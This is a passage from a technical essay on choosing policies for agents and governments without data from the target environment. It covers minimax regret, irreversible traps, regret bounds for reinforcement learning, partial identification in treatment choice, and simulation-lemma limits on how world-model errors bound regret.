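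They prove that every rule has a maximum regret of 1, no matter how large the sample from both routes is or how the rule uses it. A sample always has some chance of being misleading, and if the better route's success rate is barely above one half, even a small chance is enough to lower the median from 1 to 0. If outcomes have no upper limit, the same construction makes maximum regret infinite for every rule. With expected values instead of medians, the coin toss has a maximum regret of ½ without data, and the sample does affect the choice.

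### Two doors

Repetition helped in the loading bays because the robot could go back to the start. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses an example from Marcus Hutter's 2005 book in which an agent chooses between two doors and can't go back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives 0 forever. The agent can't tell which door is which.

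Let q be the probability that a policy takes the left door, and let the agent act for T steps. If the left door is the good one, the best policy earns T and this one earns qT on average, so its regret is (1 − q)T. If the right door is the good one, its regret is qT. The two regrets add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2 for every policy, and a coin toss achieves this minimum. The agent learns which door is good as soon as it has gone through one, but its actions can no longer affect its reward.

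In the loading-bay example, the expected total loss stopped growing at 511.5, however many attempts followed. Here the loss grows in proportion to T, and the regret per step never falls below one half in the worse of the two environments. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the good door is worth 100 and the bad one 0, so every policy still has a maximum regret of at least 50.

A cautious option lowers maximum regret but doesn't stop it growing. Suppose the robot can also stay outside and earn 0.6 per step. If it always does so, its regret is 0.4T in both environments. This is better than the coin toss, but regret keeps growing at the same rate because the robot never learns which door is good. Waiting for a while and then choosing a door does no better, because the robot learns nothing while it waits.

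Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version in which one action yields a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment the actions are swapped. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the problem "Heaven or Hell" because an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk taking it. They group the solutions into assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge of what is safe, and letting it ask for help.

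### When the agent can always get back

Most of the theory of learning by acting assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure how hard recovery is by the diameter of an environment. The diameter D is the average number of steps that the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. If the longest trip between two places in a warehouse takes 50 steps by the fastest route, D is 50. In the two-door example D is infinite, because no policy leads from one room to the other.

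Their algorithm, UCRL2, is given the number of states and actions but not what the actions do. It counts the observed transitions and rewards and forms the set of all environments statistically compatible with them. It then picks the environment in that set with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for that environment. It updates the set and picks again whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. This is the opposite of worst-case planning, and it is reasonable here because acting on a mistaken guess generates data that correct it, and getting back from a bad region takes at most D steps on average.

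For an environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

Regret here is undiscounted, and the benchmark is T times the best long-run average reward. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the regret per step tends to zero as T grows. It holds for every environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, a far larger set than the environments with two doors or 1,024 bays. If rewards span a range wider than 1, the bound is multiplied by the width of that range.

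For any algorithm, Jaksch and colleagues also construct an environment in which the expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T)

once T is at least DSA, with mild conditions on the other quantities.

These guarantees can take a long time to become informative. No policy can have a regret much above T, so UCRL2's bound is vacuous until it falls below T. In a small environment with 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 50, with δ = 0.05, that takes about 9.5 trillion steps, or some 30,000 years at ten decisions a second. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, since the lower limit after 50,000 steps is only 750, or 1.5% of T. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents a variant whose regret grows like √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this falls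 below T after DSA = 50,000 steps in the same environment.

Maximum regret can be uninformative even when every environment in the set has a finite diameter, because the diameters may still be arbitrarily large. With 10 states and 10 actions, the lower limit implies that for any T of at least 2,000, some environment in the set with a diameter of T/100 forces a regret of at least 0.015T. Maximum regret therefore grows at least in proportion to T unless the operator limits the diameter, just as the bettor had to limit θ.

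*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies an agent that doesn't know whether the diameter is finite. Its example is a family of environments with diameter 1/ε. For any positive ε, the best long-run average reward is 1. At ε = 0, the diameter is infinite and the best average is only ½. The agent can't distinguish a tiny ε from zero in a finite time, so it can't safely stop looking for the better region. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret in such a case without prior knowledge. In its experiments with an infinite diameter, regret grew logarithmically for an algorithm with prior knowledge and like √T for one without it.

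Some one-way passages are harmless. A robot that drives down a ramp at the start of its shift and can't get back up may lose nothing. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, the one-way diameter, and extends the guarantees to environments with states that the agent can never re-enter once it leaves.

### General environments

All these bounds assume a finite list of states that the agent can recognise. A robot with a camera never sees the same picture twice, and what happens next may depend on its whole history. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies such environments, using an agent that starts with a prior over a countable class of them. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates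 its beliefs and draws again. In expectation, the gap between its policy's value and the best value still achievable shrinks to zero.

To bound regret too, Leike and colleagues need an assumption called recoverability, which they describe as unavoidable. Compare an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step t with one that has behaved optimally, and let both behave optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their remaining values tends to zero as t grows. The two-door example violates this assumption. In recoverable environments, the agent's regret grows more slowly than T, given some conditions on discounting. Leike and colleagues don't prove a rate, and they think a concrete one is probably impossible for classes this large, so the theorem gives an operator no numerical bound on regret over the first thousand steps.

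Geometric discounting makes recoverability much harder to satisfy. With γ = 0.99, an agent 50 steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 per step loses 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of its remaining value. This share is the same at step 10 and at step 10,000, so the loss never tends to zero. Leike's thesis therefore relies on discount functions that make the agent look further ahead as time passes, so that walking the same 50 steps back loses a smaller and smaller share.

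Other guarantees avoid the problem by changing the benchmark. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls a policy optimal in the long run if its value approaches the best value still available from the agent's current position. They point out that an agent meets this standard even after entering a hell it can't leave, because every policy is equally bad there. Kosoy makes the same criticism of methods that divide time into episodes and treat damage from earlier episodes as given. Because algorithms built to learn in sufficiently general classes of environments try everything, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy restores a bound on ordinary regret by letting the agent hand over some actions to an adviser who never enters traps.

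Whether a warehouse robot's fall counts toward its regret depends on the benchmark. If the robot drives off a loading dock in the first minute, its regret is close to the largest possible relative to the best policy from the start, but zero relative to the best policy for a robot that has already fallen.

### A number the agent can't work out

Anyone can calculate the regrets for the bet, the bays and the doors by hand because each environment is fully described. Maximum regret depends only on the policy and the set of environments, so an agent can calculate it without any data from its own hall if it has a full description of every hall in the set.

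Often the agent has only a label for the set of possible environments, such as "every warehouse now operating in Germany." The label is clear, and any given policy has a definite maximum regret over these warehouses. But the agent can't calculate that regret without knowing what its actions would do in each warehouse, and a world model trained elsewhere doesn't reliably contain that knowledge.

A set of simulators would contain it, but the computation may still take too long. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes computation as the main challenge in using statistical decision theory. Suppose a simulator has 20 features that can each be on or off, such as a ramp or a second entrance. It can then describe 1,048,576 halls, and calculating maximum regret requires finding the best policy for each one. If each hall takes an hour, this would take about 120 years on one machine.

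Checking only a sample of halls can miss the one with the highest regret, and rough estimates distort the maximum. Suppose a policy's true regret is 5 in each of 1,000 halls, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The largest estimate will be about 37 on average, because it comes from the hall with the largest positive error. Researchers who train agents on regret therefore use proxies for it.

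### When the real environment is not in the set

Every number so far applies only to the environments in the set. Bold's maximum regret of 2 was correct for clear and crowded aisles, but in a hall where bold is worth −50 and safe 4, its regret is 54. An agent that assumes the bet pays between −100 and 100 will toss a coin, which keeps its expected regret to at most 50 if the assumption holds, but if the bet pays 300, its expected regret is 150.

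The error can also go the other way. If both doors lead to the bad room, every policy has zero regret, although the maximum regret over the two original environments was T/2.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* says that a planner may use a simplified model to come up with a policy, but should judge that policy over all the states considered possible, not just those the model can represent. The operator could, for instance, find a driving policy by planning in ten learned models and then calculate its maximum regret over a much wider set of simulated halls. This would identify a policy that is good only within the ten models, but not possibilities missing from the wider set, which somebody also had to specify.

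Observations can show that a set of environments is too narrow. If the wheels slip on at most 10% of braking attempts in every environment in the set, the chance of the robot slipping on 30 of its first 100 attempts is less than one in a million in each of them. If that happens, the operator can discard the set, but only after the robot has braked a hundred times in the real hall.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the class of environments contains the real one. Leike and colleagues assume a class large enough to do so, and suggest all computable environments as an example. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider the assumption harmless because their class is similarly large, although they accept that this makes the calculations intractable.

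Maximum regret over such a class is useless for choosing a policy. The class contains both orders of the two doors. It also contains versions of the loading bays in which the robot can't turn round. After ten junctions, the robot reaches one of 1,024 bays. One bay gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and the other 1,023 trap the robot and give no reward. Over 10,000 steps, the best policy gets a total reward of 9,990, and every policy has a maximum regret of at least 9,980. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case only over the world models that are most probable given its observations. Identifying these models requires a prior, which worst-case rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

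## Deciding for an environment that has supplied no data

An operator with no data from the new hall usually has data from other halls. Those data help only if results in the other halls are related to results in the new one, and the operator has to assume that relation. Governments face the same problem when they consider a programme that only other countries have tried. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, work out what such a government should choose under admissibility, maximin and minimax regret.

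### Borrowing from other countries

Country 0 can adopt a new programme or keep the status quo. The status quo is worth 0, and the programme is worth μ₀, its unknown effect in country 0. Trials in other countries have produced estimates of the programme's effect there. The estimate Yᵢ from country i equals the true effect μᵢ plus a normally distributed error with known standard deviation σᵢ (the standard error). A decision rule turns the estimates into a probability of adopting the programme. In the warehouse, the countries are halls, the status quo is slow driving, and the programme is fast driving.

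The tie between countries is a smoothness assumption. Let dᵢ be the distance between country i and country 0 in some measured characteristics. The government assumes that the effect changes by at most C per unit of distance, so for every country i

μᵢ − C·dᵢ ≤ μ₀ ≤ μᵢ + C·dᵢ

Montiel Olea and colleagues take their numbers from an earlier empirical study. Two countries lie at distances of 7.5 and 7.9 from country 0, and their standard errors are 3.9 and 2.4. Because C is 2.5, the effect in country 0 is within 18.75 of the effect in the nearer country and within 19.75 of the effect in the other.

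Suppose both trials were so large that they revealed the effects exactly, and both effects were 0. The effect in country 0 could still be anything from −18.75 to 18.75. This is partial identification, in which even unlimited data of the available kind leave several answers possible. Larger trials reduce the standard errors but not the 18.75, which comes from C and the distance.

The same mathematics applies to the driver with the radio. Here the unknown is how much of the difference between fast and slow trips comes from what the driver heard. If the operator can bound that amount by k, then k replaces C times d, and a longer log doesn't reduce k.

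### Admissibility and maximin give no help

A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If country 0 had run its own trial, the only admissible rules would be those that adopt the programme when the estimate exceeds a fixed cut-off. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification.

To see why, suppose that rule B beats rule A in this sense. When the effects in the observed countries leave the sign of μ₀ open, B does worse than A for negative μ₀ if it adopts more often, and for positive μ₀ if it adopts less often. So B must adopt as often as A, on average over the errors, for every such combination of effects. With normally distributed errors, two rules whose averages agree over a region of effects are practically the same rule, so B can't be better than A. So even a rule that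 adopts the programme only after disastrous estimates is admissible.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose there is one observed country, μ₀ is within 1 of the effect there, and the estimate of that effect is never off by more than 1. If the estimate is above 2, the programme must work in country 0, and if it is below −2, the programme must do harm there. A rule that acts on the estimate in those two cases and otherwise tosses a coin beats one that always tosses a coin.

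Maximin does pick a rule, but the rule ignores the estimates. Even in an environment where the programme does harm everywhere, errors could make the estimates look good, so any rule that adopts the programme for some estimates has a negative expected value there. Never adopting is worth 0 in every environment. A government that follows maximin therefore keeps the status quo even if every trial found a large benefit, and Savage complained of this ultra-pessimism. If the value of the status quo is also unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically ranks all rules equally. The operator's position is closer to this second case, because nobody has driven slowly in the new hall either.

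### When minimax regret requires a coin toss

Let k be C times the distance to the nearest country; in the example, k is 18.75. If the true effects in both observed countries are 0, μ₀ could be k or −k. The estimates have the same distribution in both cases, so any given rule adopts the programme with the same overall probability q. Its regret is (1 − q)k if the programme works and qk if it does harm. These add up to k, so the larger is at least k/2, which means no rule can have a maximum regret below about 9.4 in the example.

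Some rules achieve this bound, but the obvious rule of adopting whenever the nearest country's estimate is positive does not. Suppose the true effect there is −4.1 and the effect in country 0 is 14.6, which the smoothness assumption allows. The estimate is then negative about 85% of the time, and the rule's expected regret is about 12.5. The regret is high because the rule rules out adoption after even a small negative estimate, which is compatible with a large benefit in country 0.

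A short calculation shows how strongly a rule may react. Let g(μ₁) be the probability that a rule adopts when the nearest country's true effect is μ₁. If μ₀ is as high as it can be, the regret is

(μ₁ + k) · (1 − g(μ₁))

At μ₁ = 0, a rule that treats benefit and harm alike has g = ½ and a regret of k/2. For k/2 to be the maximum, the regret must not rise when μ₁ moves away from 0 in either direction. Its slope at 0 is ½ − k·g′(0), so g′(0) has to be 1/(2k). For the obvious rule, g′(0) is 1/(σ₁√(2π)), where σ₁ is the nearest country's standard error. The two are equal when

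k = √(π/2) · σ₁

or about 1.25 standard errors. If k is smaller than this, there is a single minimax-regret rule, which adopts when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive and never randomises. If k is larger, no rule of that kind is optimal. In the example the threshold is about 4.9 and k is 18.75, so the government is far into the region where it has to randomise.

One optimal rule there rejects the programme if the nearest country's estimate is below about −18.75 and adopts it if the estimate is above about 18.75. In between, the probability of adoption rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so it is about 77% for an estimate of 10. Another optimal rule replaces the straight line with a cumulative normal curve, so the probability never reaches 0 or 1. For an estimate of 19, the straight-line rule always adopts, while the other adopts with a probability of 91%. Any mixture of the two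 rules is also optimal, because its regret in each environment is an average of theirs. There are therefore infinitely many optimal rules. All of these rules ignore the farther country, although its estimate is more precise.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey, treats this lack of a unique answer as the paper's main message. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose breaking the tie by choosing the rule that randomises over the smallest range of estimates. Among symmetric rules whose probability of adoption rises smoothly with the estimate, that is the straight-line rule. In the example, it also has a lower worst-case regret than the normal-curve rule for every nonzero effect in the nearest country. The tie-breaker is reasonable, but it goes beyond minimax regret, under which the two rules tie.

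### More data from the same place

The minimax regret of k/2 depends only on the distance and on C, and it grows without limit as C does. It does not depend on the standard error. If the nearest country repeated its trial with a hundred times as many participants, the standard error would fall from 3.9 to 0.39, but the minimax regret would stay at 9.4.

| C | Possible gap between country 0 and the nearest country | Minimax regret |
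|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 75 | 37.5 |

In the row for C = 0, the programme has the same effect everywhere, so the government can pool the two trials, and only sampling error remains. This assumption accounts for the entire drop from 9.4 to 0.35, and decision makers often make it without saying so. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the common case in which researchers have studied one group of people and a decision maker applies their finding to everyone else for lack of other evidence.

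The estimates are still useful. A government with no estimates from anywhere has infinite maximum regret, and a single estimate from the nearest country reduces it to 9.4. A larger trial in that country helps if the effect there is far from 0, but it doesn't lower the maximum of 9.4, which occurs where that effect is 0. If the government knew the effect there to be exactly 10, the effect in country 0 would lie between −8.75 and 28.75, and the best random choice would have a maximum regret of 6.7. If the known effect were above 18.75, there would be no regret.

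A trial in a more similar country does lower the minimax regret. With C still at 2.5, a trial in a country at a distance of 2 would bring it down to 2.5, provided the trial's standard error is below 4. A trial in country 0 with the old standard error of 3.9 would bring it to 0.66 or less. For the operator, a few runs in a hall much like the new one are more useful than another year of recordings from a less similar hall.

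### An action that nobody recorded

In the countries example, the programme has at least been tried somewhere. Yu proves a matching result for recordings in which one action never occurs. As in Yu's earlier example, there are two environments, and the recorded agent always took action 0, so the recordings from both are identical. The agent now chooses once. Action 0 gives a reward of ½ in both environments, while action 1 gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Any method that learns only from the recordings must behave the same way in both environments.

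Let p be the probability that the learned policy takes action 1. In the environment where action 1 yields a reward of 1, the best policy earns 1 and the learned policy earns ½ + p/2 on average, so its regret is (1 − p)/2. In the environment where action 1 yields a reward of 0, the best policy earns ½ and the learned policy earns ½ − p/2 on average, so its regret is p/2. The two regrets add up to ½, so the larger is at least ¼ for any learning method and any length of recordings. It equals ¼ only when p = ½, which means choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss.

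A policy that imitates the recordings exactly never takes action 1, so p is 0 and its maximum regret is ½. Maximin picks the same policy, because action 0 guarantees a payoff of ½ and action 1 guarantees only 0. A planner that uses a world model and takes the action with the higher predicted payoff does no better here. Depending on the model's prediction for action 1, it either always or never takes that action, and its maximum regret is ½ in both cases.

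One trial of action 1 shows which environment the agent is in, and its regret from then on is zero. Yu counts the trial as training data, so the theorem leaves out the regret from the trial itself, which is at most ½ here. An agent that faces the same choice a thousand times can try action 1 first and lose at most ½ in total. If it never sees the outcomes of its actions, its maximum regret is at least 250. The loss from the trial is this small only because a bad result does no lasting damage. If action 1 led through one of the two doors, the agent would learn just as much but couldn't use what it learned.

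The ¼ is again k/2, where k = ½ is the largest possible difference between the two actions. In both problems, two environments produce the same data but have opposite best actions, so the lowest worst-case regret an agent can guarantee is k/2.

### What could play the part of C in a world model

To use the smoothness assumption, the operator needs a way to measure the distance between halls and a limit on how much the advantage of fast over slow driving can change per unit of that distance. The limit has to hold for real halls, including the new one.

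Developers can impose such a limit on a network. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), training adjusts the weights so that the predicted next latent state never changes by more than a constant times the change in the current one. The developers know this constant exactly because they chose it, but it describes the network, not the halls. A network that made the same prediction for every hall would have a constant of 0, however much the halls differed.

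Guarantees for world models usually assume information that is missing when an environment has supplied no data. *Deep SPI* (2025), which proves conditions under which a policy trained with a world model improves on an earlier one, assumes smoothness constants for the latent dynamics. *ATLAS* (2026) bounds the error of a multi-step prediction, given a limit on the one-step error at all the states being compared. In an environment without data, nobody has measured that one-step error. The safety proof in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends on how sensitive the true traffic dynamics are to the current state. Since the true dynamics are unavailable, the paper openly substitutes the sensitivity of the world model.

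There is evidence that this proxy can be far too low. *The Flip Test* (2026) tests video world models on pairs of nearly identical scenes that lead to opposite outcomes. Among pairs with a clear result, the 11 models predicted the same outcome for both scenes in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. Anyone who estimated C from the models' behaviour would have set it too low, because the predictions mostly stayed the same when the correct outcome reversed.

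Distance in the latent space has a related defect, because two environments that call for different routes can be almost no distance apart. For example, the encoder in Hansen and Wang's model mapped an unfamiliar maze to a familiar one with different walls. If two such environments coincide exactly in the latent space, no finite C is large enough.

The halls that have supplied data give the operator only a lower bound on C. If the advantage of fast driving differs by 10 between two halls that are 4 units apart, C is at least 2.5. More halls can raise this bound, but they can't show that the new hall won't require a higher C, because the effect may jump anywhere between the observed points. The distance is also a choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues concede that C only looks like a single free parameter, since someone has to decide how to weigh the characteristics against each other. Physics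 supplies bounds in a few cases. Braking distance is inversely proportional to grip, so a known range of grip gives a known range of braking distances, but no such law covers the effect of a locked fire door.

Random sampling of training environments can replace the smoothness assumption. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the training environments come from a probability distribution. The bound on the learned policy's shortfall then tightens with the number of training environments and with how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour. This suits an operator who opens many similar halls and cares about the average, but it is weaker protection for one particular hall. A policy that works in all of 100 randomly chosen halls could still fail in 3% of halls, since a policy with that failure rate would pass all 100 about one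 time in 20.

### How well world models transfer

Recent experiments show how much depends on the choice of distance. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained small world models in one room of a simulated four-room building and tested them in the other rooms without further training. Actions had the same effects in every room, so what the models learned should have carried over. Models given the agent's coordinates and direction made larger prediction errors in the new rooms, and the errors grew as the coordinates moved further outside the training range. Error stayed much more stable for models given the distance to nearby obstacles, and models given both inputs fell in between.

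Moving to another room changes the coordinates a lot but often changes the distances to obstacles only a little, so the C required for the same building depends heavily on how the model represents it. Mesbah and Wu caution that the obstacle distances suit this particular test, and that real sensors mix useful and misleading information. One of their two methods learns its own latent space, but that alone didn't remove the dependence on location. The study is small, but it covers the easy case in which only the location and the layout change.

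World models also make errors when familiar elements appear in new combinations. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests them on tasks where each aspect of the situation and each action is within the range of the training data, but expert recordings rarely combine them. Several families of models failed consistently. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) finds that image and video models tend to show objects interacting in the way most common in their training data, even in unusual scenes where something else should happen. Comparing each aspect of a situation separately with the training data is therefore a poor way to judge how accurate a model will be.

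Other results are more encouraging. According to *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a video model trained only to predict pixels learned a law of forced motion that held in cases it hadn't seen, although it couldn't infer the state of the motion from a single frame. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a robot controller built on a video generator. In tests on real robots, it generalised better to new tasks and environments than leading controllers that map images and instructions to actions.

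These results make it more plausible that a world model will be useful in a new hall, but they don't limit how badly it can do there, because a model with a better average can still do very poorly in one place. The warehouse robot, for example, always crossed the empty floor but almost never got through the blocked course.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in problems like these for two decades. His main argument in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) is that a policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal", meaning close to the best choice in every environment considered possible. A maximin choice, by contrast, can be far from the best when conditions are good.

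The argument also supports dividing a population between two options. Let M(A) be the most by which option A could be better than option B, and M(B) the most by which B could be better than A. Minimax regret assigns B the share

M(B) / (M(A) + M(B))

This is the formula for the bet with unequal limits, with population shares in place of probabilities. When the trials are large enough that sampling error no longer matters, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends solving the problem as if the estimates were exact. The formula would then give the straight-line rule if only the nearest country had run a trial. A trial in a second country can narrow the range of possible effects in country 0 and so change the share.

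Dividing a fleet of robots between the two speeds is more attractive than tossing a coin for a single robot. If half the fleet drives fast and half slowly, the operator is certain to get the average result, apart from differences between robots and trips. The division is also an experiment, because after the first shift the operator has data on both speeds from the hall itself and can change the share of robots driving at each speed. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. It provides the trial of action 1 that Yu's learner lacks, without a separate decision to explore.

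Manski also shows that assumptions other than a smoothness constant can replace data. Cancer drug trials often compare no treatment with the highest tolerable dose, without testing the doses in between. It is usually credible that a higher dose never makes the drug less effective and never removes a side effect, which limits the possible results of a middle dose. Suppose, by analogy, that tests in the hall show 40% of deliveries on time and no collisions at low speed, and 90% on time with collisions on 10% of trips at high speed. If an on-time delivery counts as 1 and a collision as −3, the average value per trip is 0.4 at low speed and 0.6 at high speed. If punctuality and collisions never decrease as speed rises, the value of medium speed is between 0.1 and 0.9. The formula assigns medium speed 37.5% of trips and high speed the rest. The maximum regret is about 0.19, compared with 0.3 for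 high speed alone.

This covers an untested action in a tested hall. Applying the results to an untested hall again requires something like C, and the argument for minimax regret is weaker there. In the example with the countries, the lowest available maximum regret is 9.4, but that is half of a number the government assumed, and it isn't near optimal.

Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. A smaller C lowers the calculated maximum regret, but he calls this gain "illusory" if the assumption is wrong. He recommends a layered analysis, which starts with weak assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and then adds stronger ones, so that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion needs.

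Montiel Olea and colleagues do this without settling on a value of C. They ask how large the possible gap k can be before minimax regret no longer favours adoption without randomising. With the nearest country's standard error of 3.9, an estimate of 10 supports such adoption as long as k is below about 10.1, which at a distance of 7.5 means a C of up to 1.35. An estimate of 4 supports it up to a k of about 5.8, or a C of 0.77, even though the effect in country 0 could then be negative. The operator can't prove that C is below 1.35, but people who know warehouses can debate whether it is.

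## How errors in a world model limit regret

A world model does not supply the constant C, the limit on how much results can differ between halls. Rigter and colleagues start instead from the model's prediction error in each possible environment. They prove that if this error is small enough in every environment, the policy that looks best in the model has low regret in all of them, whatever the reward function. The operator would then need a limit on the error in each hall, but would not need to know the best achievable value there or the value of the robot's own policy.

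### The same policy in the model and in reality

The proof relies on the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. The lemma bounds the gap between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real environment.

Suppose the robot follows a policy π, and the model and the real hall give the same rewards, between 0 and 1, for the same states and actions. Compare two runs. In one, the model generates the first transition and the real hall generates all the later ones. In the other, the real hall generates every transition. The first reward is the same in both runs, and they differ only in the distribution of the state after the first step. From that state onwards the true value is between 0 and 1/(1−γ). If the total variation error of the first prediction is e₀, the values of the two runs therefore differ by at most

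γ · e₀ · 1/(1−γ)

If the model also generates the second transition, this adds at most γ² · e₁ · 1/(1−γ), where e₁ is the average error at the second step. Replacing every transition in this way turns the real run into a run entirely inside the model. Writing V̂ for the value in the model, the total is

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ (γe₀ + γ²e₁ + γ³e₂ + …) / (1−γ)

Let e be the average error over the whole run, with later steps counting for less in the same way as later rewards. The sum in brackets is then γe/(1−γ), so

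|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ γe / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single wrong step can change everything after it, and the other because every step can be wrong. Rigter and colleagues have 2γe/(1−γ)² here because they use a general inequality that also allows negative values.

### From value errors to regret

Let π̂ be the best policy in the model and π* the best policy in the real hall. The planner chooses π̂, so V̂(π̂) is at least as high as V̂(π*). Adding this non-negative difference to the regret gives

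V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

If a planner chooses the policy its model values most, regret is at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. For example, suppose the model values fast driving at 60 and slow driving at 50, and each value is off by at most 8. The planner chooses fast driving. In the worst case, fast driving is worth 52 and slow driving 58, so the regret is 6. If the model had valued them equally, the regret could have been 16.

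Each bracket compares one policy's values in the model and in reality, so the lemma applies to both:

regret ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · (e* + ê)

Here e* is the average error along the best policy's path through the model, and ê is the average error along the chosen policy's path. Both are necessary because, if the model wrongly shows a door as locked, the chosen policy may avoid the door and never encounter the error. The best policy tries the door, so the error still counts toward e*.

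Developers often train a world model before anyone has specified a task. Without a reward function, they know neither π* nor π̂. Rigter and colleagues therefore introduce an exploration policy, defined as the policy with the highest average prediction error in the model. Let e(θ) be that highest average in environment θ. Neither e* nor ê can exceed it, so for every reward function

regret in θ ≤ 4γ/(1−γ)² · e(θ)

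"Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models" calls the underlying problem reward-free minimax regret. The goal is to find the world model whose own best policies have the smallest maximum regret over all environments and reward functions. Since nobody can compute this directly, the paper proposes minimising the largest value of e(θ), the model's error in environment θ. Its introduction describes the two problems as equivalent, but the proof establishes only an upper limit on regret, so the model with the smallest maximum error need not have the smallest maximum regret.

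*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing random static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly, but it still gives every policy the right value if rewards don't depend on the screen. A guarantee for every reward function also has to cover tasks that do depend on the screen, so its bound must include this error in full.

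Dann and colleagues also explain why an average over recordings can't replace e(θ). A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a planner learns to visit repeatedly. They prove that finding the policy that best exposes a simulator's errors is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the one-step error as the reward. In a small two-dimensional control task, collecting data this way reduced the error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method compares the simulator's transitions with real ones, so it can't begin until the real environment has supplied some.

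### The assumptions

The derivation assumes an exact planner, meaning one that finds the best policy in the model for any reward function. Rigter and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the model can generate unlimited practice data. If the planner is inexact and its policy is worth up to 2 less than the best one in the model, the limit on regret rises by only 2.

The assumption about the encoder is harder to satisfy. The latent state has to retain enough information that some latent dynamics would give every policy exactly its real value. The total variation errors then measure the distance between the learned latent dynamics and these ideal ones. When an encoder fails to distinguish two mazes, as Hansen and Wang's did, no latent dynamics can be right for both, and the theorem doesn't apply.

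The encoder assumption also hides the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The theorem limits the regret of a policy that is best in the model for one θ, as though the latent state revealed θ. In the two-door example, the robot sees the same picture in both environments before it chooses, so the encoder maps both to the same latent state. The model's error is then at least ½ in one of the environments, as with Yu's untried action.

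### How small the error has to be

With γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1−γ)² is 39,600. Regret can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if the average error is below 100/39,600, or about 0.25%. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 360 and regret can't exceed 10, so the error must be below about 2.8%. In general the limit is (1−γ)/(4γ), so a planner that looks ten times as far ahead needs a model roughly ten times as accurate for the bound to be useful.

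Some of this strictness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the usual lemma with half of Rigter and colleagues' constant, and then improve it further. The usual argument adds up the errors of all steps. With an error of 1% per step, the accumulated error after 200 steps is 200%, although two distributions can't be more than 100% apart. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions instead, and at least 99% of it survives each step. After 200 steps the distributions are at most 87% apart. If the error is at most e in every state, this gives

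|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−e))

Regret is at most twice this. The table compares the resulting limits for γ = 0.99, assuming the same error e at every step. Regret can't exceed 100 in this setting, so a limit of 100 or more adds no information.

| Error per step | Rigter and colleagues | Usual lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 39.6 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
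| 0.25% | 99 | 49.5 | 39.7 |
| 0.5% | 198 | 99 | 66.2 |
| 1% | 396 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 100% | 39,600 | 19,800 | 198 |

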